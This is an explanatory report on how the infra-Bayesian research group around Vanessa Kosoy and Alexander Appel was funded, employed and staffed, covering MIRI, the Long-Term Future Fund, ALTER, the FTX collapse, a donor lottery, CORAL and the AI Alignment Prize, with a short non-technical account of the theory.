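# How the infra-Bayesian research group was funded, housed and staffed, from independent work to ALTER and CORAL

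## The research agenda, the people and the kinds of support

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to model exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel posted its first results online in 2020. The theory is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda (LTA), a wider research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents that would let researchers prove that an alignment method works under stated assumptions.

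Kosoy and Appel are the core of the small group that does this work. Others have joined them as employees or as trainees whom Kosoy mentored. Private foundations, individual donors and a British government agency have funded the work. Kosoy began as an independent researcher, and an Israeli nonprofit then hired people to work on the agenda. A project inside an American charity followed in 2023, and the group now works under the name CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory.

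### What the agenda aims at

Kosoy's overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), compares the hoped-for result with cryptography. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, but those assumptions may not hold in practice, for example if a user picks a birthday as a password. Kosoy wants similar proofs for AI designs. Checking the assumptions would be a separate job that may draw on physics or cognitive science.

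Her starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI weighs every program that might be generating its observations, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, even in principle. Kosoy lists other defects, which are also the problems the agenda tries to solve. Nothing guarantees that AIXI does well in any particular environment. Its goals can refer only to what it observes. It judges simplicity from the agent's own viewpoint, whereas a physicist would judge it in terms of the laws of nature. And the theory gives no way to work out whether a real system, such as a human being, is an agent and what it wants.

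Infra-Bayesianism addresses only part of this list, and Kosoy complains in the overview that people often mistake it for the whole. A grant for the agenda may therefore fund work other than infra-Bayesianism. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy sought funds for a third CORAL researcher. She named compositional learning theory, metacognitive agents and work on several agents at once as focus areas, and described only the last as drawing on infra-Bayesianism.

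### Infra-Bayesianism and the coin

An ordinary Bayesian agent keeps a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might see, and shifts its confidence among them as evidence arrives. The guarantees that this will work assume that the list includes the true description of the world. Kosoy explained in a March 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, that a real agent cannot count on this because the world is more complex than any model that fits inside the agent, and may contain other agents that are modelling it. Learning theorists use the term "nonrealizability" for cases where the true description is not on the list.

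Her remedy is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless string of zeros and ones in which every even-numbered digit is zero. A single probability distribution must also assign probabilities to the odd-numbered digits, and those may be badly wrong. A hypothesis can instead be the set of all distributions in which the even-numbered digits are certainly zero, which leaves the odd-numbered ones unconstrained. The agent can then learn the pattern and use it, whatever the other digits are.

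When an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, a bet can have a different expected value under each. The agent chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest, a rule known as maximin.

For example, the agent might know only that a coin's chance of heads, *p*, lies between 0.4 and 0.7. A ticket that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected payout of 10*p*, which is between $4 and $7, so the agent values it at $4. The opposite ticket, which pays $10 on tails, has an expected payout of 10(1 − *p*), which is between $3 and $6, so the agent values it at $3. If each ticket is priced at $5, the agent declines both, because in the worst case it expects to lose $1 on the heads ticket and $2 on the tails ticket. A Bayesian who had settled on *p* = 0.55 would value the tickets at $5.50 and $4.50 and would buy the heads ticket.

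If the agent holds both tickets, one of them must pay, so the pair is worth exactly $10, although the separate values add up to only $7. The two worst cases cannot happen together, because a coin biased against heads favors tails. An agent that already owns the heads ticket would therefore pay up to $6 for the tails ticket, twice what it would pay for the tails ticket alone. The whole theory favors hedging in this way. In the full version, the agent holds many such sets as rival hypotheses and takes a weighted average of their worst cases.

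Sets of probabilities and worst-case rules predate Kosoy's work and come from a field called imprecise probability, which economists already use. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part teaching sequence, uses only plain sets until its last part. The new mathematics begins with problems such as updating. If the agent simply updates each distribution in its set when evidence comes in, it may abandon the plan it judged best beforehand, because it forgets the outcomes it was hedging against. Kosoy and Appel fixed this by attaching two numbers to each distribution, which record how likely the present situation was at the outset and what the agent stood to gain or lose in the situations that did not arise.

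### Why the work is hard to staff

Kosoy writes in her overview that the LTA has many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. She was answering Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had argued that adding researchers to the same alignment programme helps little. In an interview for beginners, she told Will Petillo that the main bottleneck was the number of people working on theory.

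Such people are scarce because the job is to prove new theorems. A typical goal is a regret bound, a proof that a learner will do worse than the best possible policy by no more than a certain amount. In March 2021 Kosoy and Appel had these bounds only for toy settings, so a newcomer would have had to extend the theory before anyone could apply it. The work also requires long preparation. Kosoy's *Learning theoretic agenda reading list*, which she uses with trainees, includes research papers on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

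Mathematicians who can do this work have well-paid alternatives. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) payout report *April 2023* that some of the fund's grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI laboratories. The LTFF uses donations to make grants to individuals and small projects, and one of its rules of thumb is to offer about 70 per cent of an industry salary.

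The work also doesn't yield a product that could pay for it. Kosoy told Petillo that the theory might make AI safer in three ways: it could be combined with a future theory of deep learning, lead to new kinds of algorithm, or support analogies between practical systems and simple ones with proofs behind them. She said that her research had little contact with experiments, and all three routes depend on results still to come, so funders can't yet judge the work by sales figures or test scores.

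The form of publication also made the work harder to judge. The first infra-Bayesian results appeared as a series of long, technical forum posts, and in 2021 Kosoy was still planning the papers. An independent researcher can avoid journal delays by posting on a forum, but posts count for little in a university job application and lack the peer review that a funder could rely on. Oliver Habryka, who assessed Kosoy's work for the LTFF, wrote in the 2023 report that he had found nobody who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. He recommended the grant anyway, relying mainly on references.

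### The people

Vanessa Kosoy earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and worked in software for more than fifteen years, mostly on computer vision, before she turned to alignment research in about 2016. She did this research in her free time until MIRI, a Californian nonprofit, began to support her as a research associate. LTFF funding later let her work on it full time. She leads CORAL's research. At the end of 2023 she was also on the board of ALTER, the Israeli nonprofit that had hired people to work on her agenda, according to its update *ALTER Israel* (2023).

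Alexander Appel, who posts as "Diffractor", developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy. The mathematics wiki nLab credits the theory to both in its entry *infra-Bayesianism*. Appel is the first author of a paper, posted by Kosoy, on regret bounds for decisions under sets of probabilities. He and Kosoy were the whole CORAL team when she sought funding for a third researcher.

David Manheim came to the agenda as an organiser. In 2021 he began setting up the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) to build up academic and policy work in Israel on catastrophic risks (Manheim, 2022, *ALTER Israel*). He heads ALTER's research and policy, and has also listed a visiting lectureship at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa.

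### Forms of support, and who bears the risk

The simplest arrangement is a salary grant to an individual. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists $100,000 for Kosoy, and a second $100,000 in April 2023 covered half of her stipend for two years while MIRI paid the other half. Bergal and colleagues note that, compared with a job, such grants lack health insurance, an office, operations support and much of the financial security. If the funder leaves, the researcher has no employer to cover the lost income. This was a real danger in July 2023, when the LTFF had $992,870.53 in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40 per cent of the grants that cleared its bar.

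When a nonprofit employs a researcher, the nonprofit bears the loss of a grant first, because it owes wages under the contract whether or not the next grant arrives. ALTER had hired a researcher for Kosoy's agenda by June 2022. How long an employer can absorb a loss depends on its reserves, and a young organisation has few. According to the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, ALTER received $320,000 from the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and most of the money was returned.

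Under fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity takes in a project that has no legal entity of its own. The US project's sponsor was AshGro, an American charity. According to its *FAQs*, a sponsored project legally becomes part of AshGro, the project's leader becomes an AshGro employee, and AshGro typically keeps 5 to 10 per cent of the project's revenue. In return, AshGro does the accounting and tax filings, and the project can take money from foundations that give only to public charities.

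Formally, the sponsor carries the risk. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide to such arrangements, says the sponsor has final responsibility for a project's assets and liabilities, and Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns that a sponsor with lax oversight can lose its tax exemption if a project misspends funds. These risks come from misconduct. If a funder merely stops paying, the sponsor loses a fee, but the project's staff lose their salaries once its balance runs out, because the sponsor runs the payroll and the project must raise the money for it.

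A regrant is a grant chosen by one person to whom a foundation has delegated part of its budget. It suits work that committees find hard to assess, because one knowledgeable person can approve it. The recipient risks losing the funding if that person loses interest or the foundation becomes insolvent.

Government money usually comes as a research contract for specified work over a fixed period. The agency may sign with one organisation, which passes part of the work to a subcontractor. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, supported the group this way. Contractors commonly do the work first and bill for it afterwards. AshGro's job advertisement *Operations Associate* lists sending invoices to the UK government as one of the tasks. A subcontractor loses its income if the agency ends the programme or if the main contractor drops the subcontracted work.

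Training programmes pay stipends to newcomers. MATS pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, at first for eight weeks, and PIBBSS places researchers from other fields with mentors over a summer. The stipend ends on a known date, and trainees may not find a job or further funding afterwards. A mentor such as Kosoy gets help without funding a salary, but may lose trainees just as they become useful. If a programme loses its own funder, its next intake shrinks.

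The group's income was less secure than its varied forms suggest. The LTFF paid Kosoy directly, and it also gave money to ALTER, $316,000 to MATS in June 2022 and $100,000 to PIBBSS for six more fellows in March 2023. One bad year at the fund could therefore have reduced support for the agenda in four ways. The fund got about 45 per cent of its own 2022 income from one foundation, Open Philanthropy.

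### Who employed or paid the group, to 2026

The record below also includes two related private sources, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and a rapid grant round called Lightspeed Grants. It also includes a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw picks which of them directs all of it. The record for May 2024 relies on Manheim (2024), in *ALTER Israel*, who reported "promising directions but no additional concrete outputs" from the American work.

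| When | Employer or home | Who paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 2016 | None; Kosoy works in her free time | Nobody at first, then MIRI | Filan; Petillo |
| November 2020 | None; Kosoy is independent | LTFF, $100,000 | Long-Term Future Fund |
| By June 2022 | ALTER employs a researcher for the agenda | ALTER's funders, including SFF, LTFF and the Future Fund | Manheim |
| April 2023 | None; Kosoy is independent | LTFF, $100,000 for half of a two-year stipend; MIRI, the other half | Bergal and colleagues |
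| 2023 | The US project starts under AshGro | Lightspeed Grants, $316,900 to ALTER for learning-theoretic work | EA Forum |
| May 2024 | The US work continues | ALTER coordinates and funds some of it | Manheim |
| Under the present name, to 2026 | CORAL, with Kosoy and Appel | About $400,000 spent in one year: ARIA, SFF and a donor lottery paid the group; MIRI and LTFF paid Kosoy directly | Kosoy |

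## Independent research paid by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund

Until ALTER hired a researcher in 2022, no organization employed anyone to work on the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy worked on it from Israel, at first in her spare time and later with money that MIRI and the LTFF paid her personally. Her main collaborator, Appel, had become interested in her forum posts and offered to tidy them up.

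### From software to alignment research

After her mathematics degree from Tel Aviv University, Kosoy chose industry over academia. She told Petillo that she had worked as an algorithm engineer, team leader, research manager and consultant, and had run her own startup. She came to AI by accident, through a paper on general intelligence by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, and the mathematics drew her in. She began to worry about risk later, when her reading led her to LessWrong, a forum where MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the dangers of AI. The argument convinced her once she could write it down formally. If an agent is a procedure that maximises some function, nothing in the mathematics makes that function match what people care about.

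Kosoy's unpaid period of alignment research began no later than 2015 and probably ended that year. By her own account, she had been posting ideas on LessWrong, MIRI invited her to some workshops, and eventually it offered to pay her. Filan introduced her on a podcast in March 2021 as having started alignment research about five years earlier, which would mean 2016. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 episode of the same podcast, put the start about seven years back, which would mean 2015. MIRI's records favour 2015. *2015 in review* (Bourgon, 2016) listed her among the research associates who had made significant contributions that year, and mentioned a large body of her work already on MIRI's research forum.

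She seems to have combined this with other work for the next five years, until the LTFF made its first grant at the end of November 2020. By March 2021, Filan was describing her as full-time.

### What a MIRI research associate was

Before 2015, MIRI's associates were mostly unpaid collaborators. MIRI's summer fundraiser that year raised $632,011, its largest total up to then, and MIRI used part of the new income to make associate a paid position for researchers at other institutions. It was also expanding its own staff. On the last day of the fundraiser, *Final fundraiser day* (2015) announced three new full-time researchers for the year.

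Malo Bourgon named seven people who had worked as associates under the new terms. Three of them, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, later joined the staff, but Kosoy never did. MIRI's *Our Team* page still listed her as an associate after the organisation changed its leadership in 2023, and listed her outside job as algorithm engineer at Epicycle Technologies.

The post brought Kosoy money, invitations and a forum to publish on, but no place in a working group. During the pandemic in 2020, many of MIRI's researchers moved into shared houses in rural areas, while Kosoy was on the other side of the world. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that the researchers found living together made research feel faster, with shorter feedback cycles.

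She also had no supervisor, and an early outside assessment suggests this may have mattered. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent results and had experts review them. MIRI chose five, including a draft by Kosoy on "optimal predictors", a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical questions it cannot settle. Two of the foundation's technical advisers and two outside reviewers read the draft and had very mixed opinions of it. The advisers compared the reviewed work as a whole with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and added that a supervised student would get substantially more done.

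That comparison covered five results by several people, so it wasn't a judgment of Kosoy in particular. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss the work with its researchers. Still, the draft was slow to reach a journal. MIRI's *July 2020 newsletter* (2020) announced that the *Journal of Applied Logics* had accepted a revised version, which now had a second author, Alexander Appel.

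### Five months in 2020

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel and Kosoy wrote as Diffractor and Vanessa, says that infra-Bayesianism began when Appel became interested in Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models" and thought they deserved one short summary. When the two went through the details, they found that the mathematics didn't work. Kosoy then found a more general structure that included her earlier ideas as special cases, and the summary grew into a series of long posts. They published the first of these in August 2020, after five months of joint work.

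An example from their introduction shows how ordinary updating can lead an agent to abandon its best plan. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails" without knowing which of two games it is playing. In the first game, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says, but if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

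If the agent plans to say "tails" whatever happens, its expected reward is 0.5 in the first game and 0.75 in the second, so it expects at least 0.5 in either game. If it plans to name the true side, it expects 1 in the first game but only 0.25 in the second. A cautious agent therefore plans to always say "tails". Now suppose the coin comes up heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one game and 0 in the other, so the two look equally good and it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To stick to the plan, the agent has to remember what it could have expected to earn if the coin had come up tails.

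Kosoy came up with most of the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled out the proof sketches and wrote everything up. They said the sequence would not exist without both of them. Three other people commented on drafts or helped edit them.

Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she turns an informal worry about AI into a mathematical problem, using the most drastic simplifying assumptions that still leave something hard to prove. Once she has a proof, she removes the assumptions one at a time. If a model's conclusion makes no sense for the original worry, she changes the model. The method needs no laboratory and hardly any computing, which helps explain how the theory's founding work could appear three months before the grant that made her a full-time researcher.

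It also allows a researcher to work far from the existing literature. In the same interview, Kosoy volunteered that the decision theorists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule, in different terms, in 1993. A year earlier, she had told Filan that she had read little about imprecise probability when the idea came to her. A colleague in the field might have pointed the pair to the paper and saved them some effort. But academics also rediscover old results, and Kosoy sees most of the novelty in the link to reinforcement learning theory, which is absent from the 1993 paper.

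### The two LTFF grants

The Long-Term Future Fund lists 29 November 2020 as the date of its first payout to Kosoy. The $100,000 grant was the largest in a regular round that totalled about $355,000. Oliver Habryka relied on strongly positive references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Almost all of them thought the agenda worth pursuing, though not all thought it the most promising direction in the field. Habryka had also read Kosoy's other work, including her detailed reviews of other people's papers, and found it useful. He wrote that this grant excited him more than any other in the round.

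Under the second grant, which MIRI matched, the two organisations together paid her about $100,000 a year for two years. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka gave a rule of thumb that self-employed people should get 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, because they pay for their own insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that rule, her stipend was equivalent to an employee's salary of roughly $71,000 to $83,000.

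The fund's report is dated April 2023, but the grant may be older, since the report covers awards from January 2022 onwards. Habryka said that Filan's podcast interview with Kosoy had not come out when he was assessing the grant. The later of her two interviews appeared in 2022, so he must have assessed the grant by then. The two years of pay probably began in 2022 or early 2023 and ended in 2024 or early 2025.

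Habryka expected the work to help mainly by exposing confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, helping other researchers choose better among approaches. He called this "deconfusion research" and warned that he was deferring heavily to other people's judgement. Kosoy has the more ambitious hope of proving that alignment methods work.

### MIRI's praise and its change of direction

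In a post at the end of 2020, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", another mathematical model of agency, as its most interesting public work of the year. It liked the range of problems to which infra-Bayesianism seemed to apply. Most of MIRI's research was secret, however, and in the same post its director, Nate Soares, announced that the main secret project had "largely failed". That project had aimed to find new foundations for AI that would not depend on today's machine-learning methods. MIRI was now considering several options for its future, including housing a wider range of research approaches, which might have given Kosoy a proper base.

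A member of MIRI's staff, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for a mathematician who could explain the theory to other researchers. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed the advertisement on to fellow mathematicians in March 2022. Demski thought the framework very promising, but after working carefully through the first three posts and returning to his notes more than once, he still could not use the ideas confidently in his own research. Several others he had talked to had given up on the posts altogether. The advertisement led to a hire. It also suggests that Kosoy had little everyday exchange with MIRI, which had been paying her for more than six years.

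MIRI then shifted from technical research towards communication and AI governance in the summer of 2023, according to its job advertisement *Technical Governance Researcher*. Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, described the new aim as international agreements to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Bourgon replaced Soares as chief executive, and Soares became president.

Kosoy did not follow MIRI's change of direction. She told Petillo that MIRI had given up on theory because its leaders thought there was too little time left to develop it. She expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, and she argued that even a successful policy campaign only gains time that somebody then has to use. She thought the best use of that time was to develop the theory, and mathematics was what she was good at anyway.

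Because of this change, the group looked for new money. In a May 2024 update, ALTER mentioned MIRI's move away from mathematical research and reported that it was applying to other organisations, partly on behalf of Kosoy's work.

MIRI was still paying Kosoy after it had begun to turn towards policy. It was one of her funders in the year before she asked for donations towards a third CORAL researcher. That request was on the front page of Manifund, a website where projects appeal for funding, by April 2025. It listed money from ARIA, whose funding ALTER had described as new in May 2024, so Kosoy must have written it between those dates. The simplest explanation for the payments is that MIRI was honouring its half of the two-year stipend, which it may well have promised before the turn. It is unclear whether MIRI renewed them afterwards.

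### Freedom, cost and dependence

The arrangement gave Kosoy unusual control over her work. MIRI changed course in 2020 and 2023, and some of its researchers left after the first change because the new direction did not suit them. Kosoy kept working on the same agenda through both changes.

The arrangement was also cheap. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which it thought would pay for four to six more full-time researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 each. Kosoy's stipend some years later was well under half of that. The comparison slightly overstates the savings, because a staff researcher's cost includes the office and support that she went without.

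Both of her funders relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, which supplied $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI had counted by December 2020 and nearly half of the LTFF's income in 2022. A change of mind at Open Philanthropy could therefore have reduced both halves of her stipend. The two funders' judgements were not independent either, because MIRI researchers were among the referees who persuaded the LTFF to fund her.

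The most serious limit was that a stipend pays only one person. In 2020, Appel and Kosoy believed they had opened a large and unusually tractable line of research, with plenty of work ready for others to take up. But they could offer newcomers only a group reading of the posts on a chat server, with invitations by private message. The LTFF's grants were for Kosoy alone, even though Appel had written up the whole theory. The US project hired Appel in 2024, nearly four years after the first posts.

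## ALTER and the researcher hired with FTX money

In April 2022, soon after Demski advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy advertised for a mathematician to prove new theorems. The employer was ALTER, the Israeli charity that Manheim had begun to set up the year before. The salary came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November, weeks after the new researcher was due to start.

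### An organisation with many projects

Manheim had worked on biological risk and policy, and in 2021 he was planning to work with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but it could not pay him. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *December 2021* that the LTFF offered to cover his salary at his own new organisation instead, and gave him $70,000 for six months. Habryka did not look into the grant in great depth, because the institute would have been happy to pay for Manheim's time.

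By June 2022, ALTER had registered as an *amutah*, an Israeli nonprofit association, and hired an operations manager. It planned to share an office with EA Israel, the Israeli group in the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

Kosoy's agenda was one of ALTER's many projects. In biosecurity, ALTER encouraged Israel to take part in the Biological Weapons Convention, which the country has not joined. It also studied metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, as a way to detect unknown pathogens. In public health, it campaigned for the government to add iodine to salt. ALTER (2023) estimated that iodine deficiency lowers the IQ of the median child born in Israel by four points. The campaign stalled because the Health Ministry did not give it priority, and by the end of 2023 the war had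 nearly halted it.

ALTER later found AI policy easier to fund than its other work. In mid-2025, it announced grants from Open Philanthropy and two SFF grantors that it could spend only on AI policy (ALTER, 2025). For other projects, it relied partly on unrestricted income from contracts.

Kosoy had joined ALTER's board by April 2022, and at the end of 2023 she was one of its eight members. As a board member, she had some influence over the organisation that would employ her collaborator. She was also the natural person to judge the collaborator's work, since Manheim's background was in policy and biological risk.

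### The early money

ALTER's first grants were small. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) lists $5,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF, for legal fees and accounting. Much larger sums followed in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund made two grants. The first was for most of ALTER's running costs, policy work and conferences over 18 months, and for grants that ALTER would make to others. The second was a regrant for the mathematician's salary.

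The Survival and Flourishing Fund also promised ALTER a grant in 2022. According to the EA Forum, the fund's support for ALTER totals $423,000. Of that, $23,000 came from a 2023 round, so the 2022 grant must have been about $400,000.

| Funder | When | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 2021 | $5,000 | Legal fees and accounting |
| LTFF | Second half of 2021 | $70,000 | Six months of Manheim's salary and set-up costs |
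| FTX Future Fund, general grant | 2022 | $320,000 | Most operations for 18 months |
| FTX Future Fund, regrant | 2022 | $200,000 | Salary for a mathematician working with Kosoy |
| SFF | 2022 | About $400,000 | More conferences and an operating reserve |

These grants total about $1 million, slightly more than half of it from FTX. In June 2022, ALTER expected to have enough money through 2024 and perhaps longer.

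### The advertisement and the hire

The regrant came from an experiment by the FTX Future Fund (2022), which had given more than a hundred people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars and invited them to recommend grants. Its staff screened the recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. By mid-June 2022 about two-thirds of these regrants were for less than $50,000, so ALTER's was large by comparison.

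The fund hoped its regrantors would know of people and projects that its own staff would have missed. The staff were mostly checking whether a grant might do damage, so they had little reason to ask how ALTER would supervise a mathematician.

Kosoy offered between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, depending on the candidate's track record, and the researcher could work remotely from most parts of the world. The maximum was well above the stipend of about $100,000 a year that the LTFF and MIRI agreed to pay Kosoy. The Future Fund expected its $200,000 to cover between one and a half and three years, which implies a salary of roughly $67,000 to $133,000 a year. At the highest advertised salary, the grant would have lasted just over thirteen months.

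The researcher could choose any open problem in the agenda, or propose a new direction if Kosoy thought it important enough. Kosoy expected the researcher to produce results "with minimal or no guidance" and write them up for academic journals or forums. ALTER would rate the work by its likely effect on the risk from AI rather than by standard academic measures.

Kosoy had worked in roughly these conditions for years. They suited someone who had invented the agenda and knew which problems mattered. A newcomer would have to learn a theory that several interested readers had failed to understand, and then find a tractable problem in it without much help.

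Kosoy also searched a fairly small pool of candidates. She posted the job on the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. When a reader suggested a job site for mathematicians, she replied that knowledge of alignment was helpful but not strictly necessary, and that she planned to search more widely later. She did not understand the academic job market and did not want to put much effort into learning about it. Recruiting on the forums took little effort and reached people who already cared about alignment, but most professional mathematicians would never have seen the advertisement.

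On 12 June, ALTER reported that a candidate for the researcher position had accepted an offer and would probably start in September or October. It later identified him as Vadim Weinstein, a mathematician.

### What the FTX collapse did to ALTER

The EA Forum's *Future Fund* dates the fund's launch to February 2022 and its closure to that November. If Weinstein started on time, he had been in the job for a few weeks to a little over two months when it closed.

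ALTER stopped using the FTX money and kept it in a separate account because it did not yet know who had a right to it. The people winding up a bankrupt company can try to recover money it gave away before the bankruptcy. FTX had also defrauded its customers, and ALTER wanted to keep open the option of returning the money to them. Meanwhile, ALTER had to find another way to pay Weinstein. At the start of 2023, it said that funders were strongly interested and that it was trying to finalise the arrangements.

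Because ALTER had received a grant from FTX, its Israeli bank then barred it from taking any money from international organisations. This blocked grants unrelated to FTX, which ALTER still had not been able to collect in early 2023. It hoped to solve the problem within months and thought that EA Israel might lend it money in the meantime.

ALTER had therefore lost the use of its FTX grants and could not access much of the money meant to protect it against such a loss. Even if the blocked grants arrived, it expected to run out of money at the end of 2023, a year earlier than planned. It also warned that it was less able to take on extra work.

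The bank problem was largely over by mid-2023. Later that year ALTER reached a settlement with the FTX Debtors, the bankrupt companies gathering assets to repay creditors, and returned all the money it had not spent. It kept roughly a third of what it called "the initial grant", money it had already spent or committed before the bankruptcy.

That phrase probably refers to the $320,000 general grant. In June, ALTER had described it as covering the next 18 months, and about five of those months had passed when FTX failed. That is a little over a quarter of the period, so ALTER could plausibly have spent or committed a third of the money. If so, it kept about $107,000 and returned about $213,000, which fits the statement on the EA Forum that ALTER gave most of that grant back. Weinstein's pay alone could hardly have used a third of the $200,000 regrant by then, since ten weeks at the top advertised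 salary would have cost about $35,000.

### The donor lottery

By mid-2023 ALTER had a promise of new money for a researcher, this time from a donor lottery. In a donor lottery, people pool the money they want to give to charity, and one winner decides where all of it goes. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to what they put in. If a hundred people each put in $1,000, each has a one in a hundred chance of directing $100,000. On average they direct the same amount as if they had given separately, but only the winner has to spend weeks studying the options.

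The winner now has a good reason to spend weeks on the choice, and the other donors don't have to spend any time on it. This makes a lottery useful for research that is slow to assess, such as Kosoy's. As with a regrant, a project has to convince only one person. But the donors pay into the pool before the draw, so the winner isn't relying on a company to stay solvent. A project can't count on a second grant, though, because the next draw will probably have a different winner, who may have no interest in mathematics.

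ALTER did not disclose the size of the promised grant or the winner's name. It intended the money to replace the FTX funding and was already recruiting another researcher. The US project, which started later that year, took over managing this money.

### Why the first hire disappointed

In the same mid-2023 update, ALTER wrote that its first hire for the agenda "was not as successful as hoped". At the start of the year, it had been excited about the progress Weinstein might make, but it was also looking for someone to take over paying his salary, which gave it good reason to sound hopeful.

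ALTER drew two lessons about hiring. Kosoy would give future researchers more guidance and more of her time, and she would hire people only once she and ALTER understood what they concretely planned to do. The 2022 advertisement, by contrast, had promised little guidance and left the choice of problem open.

ALTER also wanted a research manager. It called the position critical, but had no money for it and expected a suitable person to be hard to find. Guiding newcomers takes time from Kosoy's own research, and in 2022 she and Appel were almost the only people who could do it. A manager could take over some of the work, such as planning and regular reviews, but would need to know the mathematics to help someone stuck on a proof.

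This short account comes from the employer, ALTER, which did not explain what it had hoped for. None of its three updates in 2023 described a theorem, paper or talk by Weinstein. He may have produced work that ALTER did not mention, or learned something useful about which problems were too hard. He may also have seen the job differently, especially if he had expected more contact with Kosoy or a more secure salary.

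ALTER also gave its verdict on the trial after less than a year, even if Weinstein started in September 2022. Even Demski had struggled with the theory, so a newcomer could easily have spent half a year learning enough to prove anything new.

The FTX collapse probably made the job harder. Within weeks of starting, Weinstein had lost the source of his salary, and Manheim had to deal with a bankruptcy and a bank that was turning away grants. The collapse also made it harder to pay for a research manager. In June 2022 ALTER had hoped to use part of its reserve to expand when it found promising opportunities, but by early 2023 it was much less able to do so.

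But the FTX collapse cannot explain the terms of the job, because Kosoy had set them seven months earlier. ALTER also did not list a research manager among its hires in June 2022, when it thought it had enough money for more than two years. In its mid-2023 update, ALTER treated the disappointing hire and its banking trouble as separate problems.

ALTER's other researcher, Ram Rachum, became its first AI safety fellow in 2023, when money was tight and the bank problem was not yet over. ALTER had met him through its conference for Israeli academics. He helped run a conference in London on disobedience in AI and wrote several papers on how agents cooperate. A major conference on multi-agent systems accepted the latest paper for 2024. He worked with academics in Israel and researchers at DeepMind, and ALTER tried to match its fellows with mentors who could oversee their research.

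Rachum's success shows that a researcher at ALTER could do well during the banking trouble, but it is weak evidence that Weinstein needed more support. Rachum started after the collapse, so he did not lose his funding in his first weeks. His field also has regular conferences where a researcher can publish a result within a year, while Weinstein had to extend a theory that only a handful of people understood.

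The hiring design therefore seems more likely to have been the main cause, with FTX's collapse making a difficult start worse. If the exchange had survived, the regrant would have funded Weinstein for at least another year on most of the advertised salaries. That might have been long enough for him to master the theory, but under the original terms he would still have had to do it largely alone.

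## Two research prizes: the agenda essay and the $50,000 contest

In September 2022, about when Weinstein was due to start work, Kosoy announced that ALTER would pay $50,000 for the best new contribution to the agenda that anyone submitted over the next year. The contest was another way to find mathematicians. Kosoy had won a research prize herself in 2018, for an essay that set out the agenda.

### The AI Alignment Prize

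The AI Alignment Prize was a private contest for new ideas about alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer, and Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, ran it, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded it. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) set no minimum length, said they would judge entries subjectively, and gave Christiano the final decision.

Kosoy won money in each of the first three rounds. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano gave her $2,000 for proofs about how well agents perform when they learn goals from each other (*Announcement*, 2018). She won another $2,000 in April 2018 for a mathematical treatment of quantilization, a method meant to limit the harm an AI does by optimising too hard.

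The third round ran from 15 April to 30 June 2018 and had 12 entrants. Kosoy won the first prize of $7,500 for *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, the forerunner of her 2023 overview. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) found the essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject, and especially liked that it explained why she had chosen her problems, so that others could disagree with her productively. They had kept largely the same rules since the first round, so Christiano presumably made the final decision on this award too.

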